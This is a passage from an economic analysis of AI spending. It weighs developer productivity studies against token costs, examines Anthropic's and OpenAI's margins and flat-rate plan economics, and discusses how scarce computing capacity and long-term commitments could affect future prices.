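Extra use therefore slightly more than offset the lower price, so token use could grow quickly while the amount companies paid barely changed. Engineering teams, for example, used more AI in October but spent less than at their summer peak. As with the market data discussed earlier, this doesn't mean that lower prices caused the extra use.

SaaStr attributed the summer stall mainly to price cuts, reasoning that a customer with a fixed amount of work pays less when each task gets cheaper. The October figures suggest that the heaviest users soon found enough extra uses to raise their spending again, despite the lower prices.

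### Does the spending pay?

A simple calculation shows how much extra work AI has to produce. Suppose an engineer costs a company $15,000 a month and produces work worth exactly that. AI pays for itself if

gain in the value of the engineer's work ≥ monthly AI cost / value of the work without AI

Spending $1,500 a month therefore requires a 10% gain to break even, and spending $7,500 requires 50%. Companies usually hope that an engineer's work is worth more than the engineer costs. If the work is worth $30,000 a month, the required gains fall to 5% and 25%.

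| AI cost per month | Gain needed if the work is worth $15,000 | Gain needed if the work is worth $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $856 | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| $1,500 | 10% | 5% |
| $7,500 | 50% | 25% |
| $10,200 | 68% | 34% |

The $856 in the first row is what an average developer spent on Claude Code at the company studied by He and colleagues.

These requirements apply to total spending. A manager deciding whether to raise spending from $1,500 to $7,500 needs to know what the additional $6,000 would buy. At the lower value of work, it would have to add 40 percentage points to the gain to pay for itself. If the first $1,500 produced a 45% gain and the next $6,000 added only 10 percentage points, the total of 55% would still meet the 50% requirement, but the company would have lost money on the additional $6,000.

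#### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which other developers usually review before it is merged. The company did not limit token use.

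Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, of which starting to use AI accounted for about 12% and accumulated use for the rest. AI could have caused more of the doubling, because the method leaves out improvements that reached every developer at once, such as automated code review. Some other methods gave much smaller effects of adopting AI, 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate gains that grow over time.

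Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests rose only about 1.7-fold in those months, so the token cost of each one rose more than tenfold. Token spending in April was still only about $19 per pull request, far less than the cost of the developer's time. At pay of $15,000 a month, that time cost about $710 per pull request before the target and $340 in April. Even if AI caused only the 1.46-fold increase in pull requests, the combined cost of the developer and the tokens fell from about $710 to $510 per pull request.

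That calculation leaves out work that moved to other people. Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. That claim is suitably limited, because reversals reveal obvious mistakes soon after a change but can miss security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain. With fewer people reading the code, such problems might also take longer to find.

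The gain varied greatly between developers. Output roughly tripled among the quarter who used AI the most, rose 5 to 26% among average users, and did not rise among light users. Productive developers may use more AI because they have more work under way, so getting everyone to use as much as the top quarter might not produce the same gain. The gain also varied with the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. The estimate for older projects was 12%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

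Developers didn't seem to be splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues had no measure of the new features' value. They also regard the company as an unusually favorable setting, so gains at other firms should be smaller.

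#### More code, but not many more releases

A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed software further towards its users. It combined data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of their AI use, and matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines of code, raised the number of commits (individual saved changes) by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with more independent agents.

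Releases to users grew by only a small fraction of the increase in coding, though sources differ on the exact figure. MIT Sloan reports that projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. Quartz (2026) reports that releases rose by 20% and lines of code by 741%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one can do little to replace the other. A standard economic formula shows how restrictive this is. If AI and human effort count equally and human effort stays fixed,

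output = (0.5 × AI effort^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3)

where AI effort and output both start at 1, and the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Raising AI effort 2.8-fold, to match the 180% increase in commits, raises output by only 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26%. The equal weights are chosen for illustration, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang's own model may be more complicated, but the example shows why a company can keep buying tokens long after they have stopped adding much.

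They also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use, according to their NBER abstract. The new apps may have drawn users away from old ones, or few people may have wanted the new ones.

#### What the two studies imply

AI that costs $1,500 a month has to raise the value of an engineer's work by 10% to pay for itself. The 46% gain in pull requests that He and colleagues found and the 20 to 30% gain in releases are both large enough to cover the cost even if some of the extra work is worth less than the old. The extra pull requests would need to be worth only about a fifth as much as the earlier ones.

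The case for spending $7,500 a month is much weaker. It requires a 50% gain, which is above the study's main estimate and well above the gain in releases. The 2.09-fold increase in pull requests would be enough if AI caused all of it. But developers at that company used an average of only $856 of Claude Code in April, so their results don't show what another company would get for spending almost nine times as much.

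Neither study measures the value of what developers produced. A pull request that fixes a payment system may be worth more than a hundred that adjust the color of a button, and a release that nobody downloads may be worth nothing. Counting pull requests and releases can also understate the benefit. An agent might help an engineer find a better design that needs less code, or build an internal tool that saves the sales team hours but never appears in an app store.

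Company profits would be a more direct measure, but so far they provide little evidence. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. This counts against claims that AI has already transformed the average business, but it can't show whether heavy spending is profitable, because most firms spend so little. If a company spends $16 a month on AI for each employee and gets back ten times as much, the gain of about $144 per employee would be hard to distinguish from everything else that affects its profits.

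### Should companies ration AI?

People who favor limits on token use can point to Amazon's throwaway tasks and to Uber's difficulty in linking token use to better features. Employees usually don't pay for the tokens they use, so without a limit, someone might reasonably spend $50 of the company's money on an agent to avoid ten minutes of dull work.

The opposite view is that companies lose more when employees use AI too little. An engineer who costs $15,000 a month costs about $94 an hour, assuming 160 working hours. If another $30 of tokens would save two of those hours, a cap that prevents it costs the company far more than it saves. Results from He and colleagues give this argument some support. At a company with no token limits, the gains grew as developers used AI more, so a strict cap in the first few months might stop people before they had learned to use the tools well. Ramp notes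 that some prominent advocates go further and recommend spending as much on AI as on an engineer's salary, but nothing in the studies above supports that particular amount.

The effect of a spending cap depends largely on how the company enforces it. Uber's employees can ask to exceed theirs, so they have to give a reason for spending more. This works if approval is quick. If a request takes an engineer and a manager half an hour each, it costs about $94 in working time, on top of the tokens. A company could approve small overruns automatically and review only large ones.

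Making a cheaper model the default is a gentler way to save. Some businesses told Ramp that standard models still performed very well for less money. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, Kharazian (2026) also expects models built for particular business uses to hold spending down because they need fewer tokens. Employees should still be able to switch to a stronger model when the work needs it, because a weaker one can cost more per finished task.

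Gartner forecasts that AI coding costs will exceed developers' salaries by 2028. At the company He and colleagues studied, Claude Code spending per developer would have to grow about 18-fold from its April level of $856 to reach $15,000. It had just grown 20-fold in nine months, but an increase from $42 to $856 is much easier to approve than one from $856 to $15,000. Once AI cost as much as an engineer's salary, it would have to double the value of the engineer's work to pay for itself, assuming that work was worth only the salary to begin with. The forecast is most plausible for companies that let agents do most of the coding and employ few engineers, because spending per engineer can rise just from having fewer of them.

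## Whether sellers can profit from heavy use

The available accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that customers as a group pay more than it costs to run the models for them. A flat-rate plan can still lose money if a few subscribers use most of the computing. Both companies also have to pay to train new models.

### How five subscribers can sink a plan

Suppose 100 people subscribe to a plan at $200 a month. Most use it lightly, but five run agents all day. The table shows what they cost the seller with no limit on use and with a limit that holds the heaviest users to $1,000 of computing each.

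| Subscribers | Cost each | Total, no limit | Total, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 light users | $50 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 15 regular users | $200 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 5 heavy users | $3,000, or $1,000 with the limit | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| All 100 | | $22,000 | $12,000 |

The limit turns a monthly loss of $2,000 into a profit of $8,000, a 40% margin on the same $20,000 of revenue. The other 95 subscribers notice no difference, which helps explain why sellers change limits more readily than prices.

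Even with the limit, each heavy user costs the seller $800 more than the fee. If all five cancelled, the monthly profit would rise to $12,000. A seller might still want to keep them, because people who reach a limit can buy metered use. If each of the five bought $1,000 of credits that cost the seller $500 to serve, the profit would be $10,500. Some heavy users might also persuade their employers to become customers.

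Heavy users have the most reason to choose a flat fee. Someone whose metered bill would be $50 saves money by paying by usage, while someone whose bill would be $3,000 saves $2,800 by subscribing. Economists call this adverse selection, a familiar problem in insurance. If the 80 light users left, the remaining 20 would cost the seller an average of $900 each. If the seller then raised the fee to $900, the 15 regular users would leave too, and the last five would cost $3,000 each.

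Real plans rarely unravel this far, because many people like a predictable bill, overestimate how much they will use, or never compare the options. But a flat fee also encourages use. Once subscribers have paid, another task costs them nothing, so they may run one that is worth ten cents to them and costs the seller two dollars. With a chatbot, subscribers had to type questions and read answers, which limited such use, but agents can work while the subscriber sleeps.

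A plan without limits can still lose money as computing gets cheaper, if heavy use grows fast enough. Suppose the cost of serving each token falls fivefold in a year, but the five heavy users run ten times as many tokens and everyone else's use stays the same. The other 95 subscribers then cost $1,400 a month in total, but the five cost $6,000 each, so the seller's monthly loss grows from $2,000 to $11,400.

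### Do customers pay less than their use costs?

A common claim is that AI companies charge less for use than it costs them to provide, and cover the difference with investors' money. The best public evidence is Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed in October 2026 and amended in November. The table uses figures from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, and from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The computing costs for the first two quarters and the first quarter's operating loss are calculated from ratios and totals.

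| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | −$0.6 billion |

If all of Anthropic's computing, including training and research, cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, the computing used to serve customers cost at most 58 cents. Customers as a group therefore covered the computing they used, with at least 42 cents of each dollar left for other costs. The figures don't give Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, because they include training and research.

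This is a recent change. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). That alone doesn't prove Anthropic was selling below cost, because much of the computing may have gone to training.

Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss, which looks like evidence of a subsidy, mainly to two other things. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it has booked years ahead. It also recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

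Anthropic's bank balance is also evidence against a large subsidy. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is less than a third of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone. This isn't a measure of profit, because a company can preserve cash by paying staff in shares or settling bills later. But investors can't have paid for most of what customers used.

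#### Could subscribers be the exception?

Anthropic's totals don't rule out a subsidy for subscribers, but one seems unlikely. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $26.3 billion from usage-based charges and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, and spent $18.8 billion on computing. If it spent 40 cents on computing for every dollar of usage-based revenue, or $10.5 billion, the remaining $8.3 billion went to subscribers, free users and training. Subscriptions would then have lost money only if free use and training together cost less than $1.4 billion. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training alone in 2025.

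If usage-based customers cost only 20 cents in computing per dollar of revenue, however, $13.5 billion of computing costs is left for subscriptions, free use and training. Subscriptions would then have lost money if free use and training cost less than about $6.6 billion, which is possible. Anthropic's business as a whole covers its computing costs, but the totals aren't enough to determine whether its subscriptions do.

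#### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's losses are much larger. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion. These figures come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, although OpenAI hasn't filed them publicly.

Even so, OpenAI seems to charge more than it spends directly on serving customers. *The Margin*, an article in an AI newsletter, estimates its gross margin at roughly 33% in early 2026, down from 40% in 2024. If the margin was also 33% in 2025, serving customers cost about $8.8 billion that year, and OpenAI's other costs were about $25 billion. *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, another newsletter analysis, estimates training costs alone at $13 billion to $25 billion, depending on how they are counted.

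Gross margins also depend on how a company accounts for the cost of serving free users. Suppose it earns $100 from subscribers and spends $40 serving them and $20 serving free users. Its gross margin is 40% if it counts the $20 as a cost of revenue and 60% if it counts it as marketing. The choice matters a great deal for ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users.

#### Is training part of the cost?

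SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, argues that training has become part of the cost of the product because AI companies can't stop doing it. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that running the models cost $2.7 billion and left $1.8 billion. Subtracting $4.1 billion for training turns that into a loss of $2.3 billion, before most salaries and other expenses.

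Whether a seller should count the cost of training depends on the decision it is making. Training costs the same however many agents a subscriber runs, so a seller deciding whether to keep that subscriber should ignore it. But a company that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model, so customers as a group or investors eventually have to pay for training.

### Why $2,000 of tokens isn't an $1,800 loss

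A subscriber who uses $2,000 worth of tokens on a $200 plan seems to cost the seller $1,800. But the $2,000 is what the tokens would have cost at list price. The seller's loss is

loss = (serving cost per dollar of list price × $2,000) − $200

| Serving cost per dollar of list price | Cost of serving the subscriber | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $200 | none |
| 30 cents | $600 | $400 |
| 50 cents | $1,000 | $800 |
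| $1 | $2,000 | $1,800 |

Anthropic's 58 cents per dollar of revenue is probably too high to use here. It includes training, and many customers pay less than list price, so each dollar of revenue represents more than a dollar's worth of tokens at list price. The true figure for serving might be near the middle of the table, in which case the seller loses money on this subscriber, though far less than $1,800.

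The cost of a token also depends on how busy the machines are. A chip has to read the whole model from memory to write each token of an answer, so sellers handle many customers' requests together and one read serves all of them (PitchBook, *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, 2026). Suppose a server costs $100 an hour and can write 50 million tokens in that time. A million tokens cost $2 when the server is full and $10 when it is a fifth full.

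A subscriber whose agents run at three in the morning may cost the seller almost nothing if the machines would otherwise be idle. At a busy time, the same work can cost the seller more than the server time, because it may have to turn away a metered customer and lose what that customer would have paid. When that happens, the real cost of serving the subscriber is closer to the $2,000 list price than to the cost of running the chips.

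### Companies that resell models

Companies that build coding tools and other products on someone else's model face the same problem with higher costs. Suppose a coding company sells the $200 plan described earlier, with the same limit on heavy use, but pays a model developer twice what the developer spends to serve the tokens. Its monthly costs are $24,000 instead of $12,000, so it loses $4,000 a month on a plan that would give the developer a 40% margin.

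The reseller can tighten its limits, charge by the token or use a cheaper model. If it moves half of each subscriber's use to a model of its own that costs a fifth as much to run, its costs fall to $14,400 and its margin becomes 28%. Cursor has taken this approach with its Composer 2.5 model, which is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The saving depends on the cheaper model doing the work well enough, since extra attempts and unhappy subscribers both cost money.

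Suppliers can also become competitors. Anthropic sells its own coding agent to the same developers who use Cursor. According to Sacra, Forbes reported that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Resellers have some protection because they can switch suppliers or use open-weight models.

Cheaper computing may not help everyone in the AI supply chain. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model one AI developer that supplies two competing companies. Each company pays to fine-tune the developer's model, which means training it further on the company's own data, and then pays again to run it. As computing gets cheaper, the developer's profits rise and consumers benefit, but the two companies' profits may fall.

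A simplified example, not taken from their paper, shows how this can happen. Two companies each earn $100. Either can improve its product and take $40 of profit from the other. If the improvement costs $50, neither makes it. If cheaper computing lowers the cost to $20, both do, because each would gain $20 if its rival did nothing and would avoid losing $40 to a rival that improved. Neither wins customers from the other, so each ends up with $80. Their customers get better products, and the developer sells more computing.

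This result is only a possibility. Both companies could gain if better products brought in enough new customers. Qian and colleagues also have in mind products that are more like specialized legal assistants than coding subscriptions. They assume a single developer, and a reseller that can choose among several should keep more of the savings.

### Choosing a menu of plans

Sellers can't see what a plan is worth to each customer, but they can offer several plans and let each customer choose. In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin (2025) study this problem for a seller with no competitors, whose customers differ in their tasks and in how much they lose from errors. They find that the seller can maximize its profit by offering a menu of two-part tariffs, each combining a fixed fee with a charge for use, and setting higher markups for heavier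 users.

Anthropic's Enterprise plan has this two-part form, charging $20 a seat plus tokens. So does its service for hosting agents, which charges $0.08 for each hour an agent is active, on top of the usual token charges. Running one agent continuously for 30 days would add only $58, so tokens would usually make up most of the bill. But large customers often negotiate discounts, which is the opposite of charging intensive users a higher markup. Competition probably explains this, since a company spending millions on tokens has good reason to ask another seller for a price.

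The theory of menus also shows when a seller gains by making its cheap plan worse. Suppose a light user would pay $30 for the small plan and has no use for the large one. A heavy user would pay $60 for the small plan and $250 for the large one. If the small plan costs $30, the heavy user can buy it for $30 less than they would be willing to pay, so the seller can't charge more than $220 for the large plan.

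Now suppose the seller tightens the small plan's limits, so that the plan is worth $20 to the light user and $35 to the heavy user. At $20, the small plan would leave the heavy user only $15 ahead, so the seller can now charge $235 for the large plan. If serving the small plan costs $5 before the change and $3 after it, and serving the large plan costs $80, the seller's profit changes as follows.

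| Customers | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 light user and 1 heavy user | $165 | $172 |
| 10 light users and 1 heavy user | $390 | $325 |

Subscribers suspect that companies tighten limits on cheap plans to sell expensive ones. This tactic makes economic sense only where heavy users are common enough. With ten light users for every heavy one, the seller loses more on the cheap plan than it gains on the expensive one.

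A seller could also charge by result. Suppose an agent costs $1 per attempt, succeeds half the time and earns $3 for each success. Each completed job then costs the seller $2 on average, leaving a profit of $1. If the success rate drops to 25%, the average cost rises to $4 and the seller loses $1 per completed job. Customers no longer pay for failed attempts, but the seller has to predict how hard the work will be, and agents predict this poorly even after inspecting the work. The seller and customer also have to agree on what counts as success, which is easier for a refund request than for a new feature in a large program.

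### When computing is scarce

Falling production costs lower prices only if sellers have enough capacity to compete for customers. Sellers short of capacity can fill their machines at prices well above cost. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, an investor newsletter, describes signs of a shortage in early 2026. Anthropic had five major outages in March, and some Claude Code users reported using up a five-hour allowance in less than 90 minutes. OpenAI had earlier borrowed computing capacity from its own research division to serve customers.

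UncoverAlpha concluded that prices for frontier models would inevitably rise. This was partly right, since Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus, but Anthropic later cut the prices of both lines. Sellers can also ration capacity by lowering usage limits or slowing responses, so a shortage may not raise list prices.

The premium for short-term computing is better evidence of scarcity because it appears in Anthropic's costs. It also means that extra use can cost more to serve than average use, since a seller that has filled the capacity it booked years ahead must rent more servers at the higher short-term rate. A sudden rise in heavy use therefore costs more to serve than the same rise with a year's notice.

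Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024, or growing 2.5-fold a year. In November, it said it expected capacity to run agents to grow more slowly than the 4.6-fold a year mentioned earlier.

Whether this growth is enough depends on demand. If sellers fill all their capacity and elasticity is constant, the price changes by

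price change = (growth in demand at the old price / growth in capacity)^(1/elasticity)

| Growth in demand at the old price | Growth in capacity | Price change if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.6-fold | falls 35% |
| 10-fold | 4.6-fold | rises 2.2-fold |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | rises 20% |

Demand is growing threefold a year, so the price would start rising instead of falling if capacity grew more slowly. The formula treats all tokens as the same product, but capacity for the newest models could be short while small models are very cheap. More efficient models ease the shortage because the same chips can do more work.

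#### Paying for the capacity

Anthropic has responded to the shortage by committing about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It must pay $69.8 billion of this in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, which is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. If those payments all counted as computing costs for the year, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue to keep those costs at 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's sales were running at $80 billion a year in October.

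Tully reports that 70% of an earlier $630 billion group of Anthropic's computing deals can't be cancelled. Most of Anthropic's customers haven't made similar commitments, and it had $13.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September. It has resources to cover a gap between revenue and computing costs, including $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic also proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

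Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that this mismatch could squeeze Anthropic's margins if demand slows. Customers might benefit, at least for a while, because a company that has to pay for a server whether or not anyone uses it gains from selling tokens at almost any price above the extra cost of producing them. In the earlier example, the company must charge $4 per million tokens to cover the rent on a half-empty server, but selling the spare capacity at $1 still earns more than leaving it idle.

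Borrowing spreads the risk beyond AI developers. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, Reuters (2026) reported that the Bank warned in late November 2026 that AI borrowing was adding to financial risks. The Bank also noted that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. If lenders pulled back while demand was still growing, companies would build fewer data centers and tokens could become more expensive. If demand collapsed first, there would be too many data centers, and tokens could become very cheap while some data center owners went bankrupt.

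### What happens to a heavy user's bill

For a customer who pays by the token, the future bill is a simple ratio:

new bill = old bill × growth in tokens / fall in price

If the price per token falls fivefold in a year, the bill stays the same when token use also grows fivefold, doubling about every five months, and rises when use grows faster.

The table follows four customers who each spend $200 a month now. The first two keep using AI of the same ability, and its price is assumed to fall fivefold a year, the slower end of the estimated five- to tenfold range. That estimate already accounts for changes in how many tokens models need, so the growth column shows growth in the amount of work these customers give the AI. The other two always use the newest model, which is assumed to cost the same per token as the previous one and to need the same number of tokens for a given job.

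| Customer | Growth in work a year | Fall in price a year | Bill after one year | Bill after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability, same work | none | fivefold | $40 | $8 |
| Same ability, more work | threefold | fivefold | $120 | $72 |
| Newest model, same work | none | none | $200 | $200 |
| Newest model, more work | threefold | none | $600 | $1,800 |

After two years, the last customer pays 25 times as much as the second for the same number of jobs, but uses a much better model. The difference would be larger if each new model also used more tokens per job.

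Anthropic's customers look more like the last row. In September 2026, its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. A few large customers may account for much of that growth, since the five largest provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

Price cuts have done little to slow this growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports Anthropic's estimate that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 3.4% of the roughly $17.6 billion in revenue it would otherwise have had in the third quarter. The effect could be larger in the fourth quarter because Anthropic made some of its cuts in September and November.

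The same arithmetic applies to a seller's flat-rate plan, with the cost of serving a token in place of its price. In the earlier example, 100 subscribers with a limit on heavy use gave the seller a 40% margin. If everyone stayed with the same model and it became five times cheaper to run, the margin would rise to 88%. If they all moved to a new model that cost as much to run as the old one did, the margin would stay at 40%. If a rival's offer also forced the seller to double the heavy users' limit, the margin would fall to 15%.
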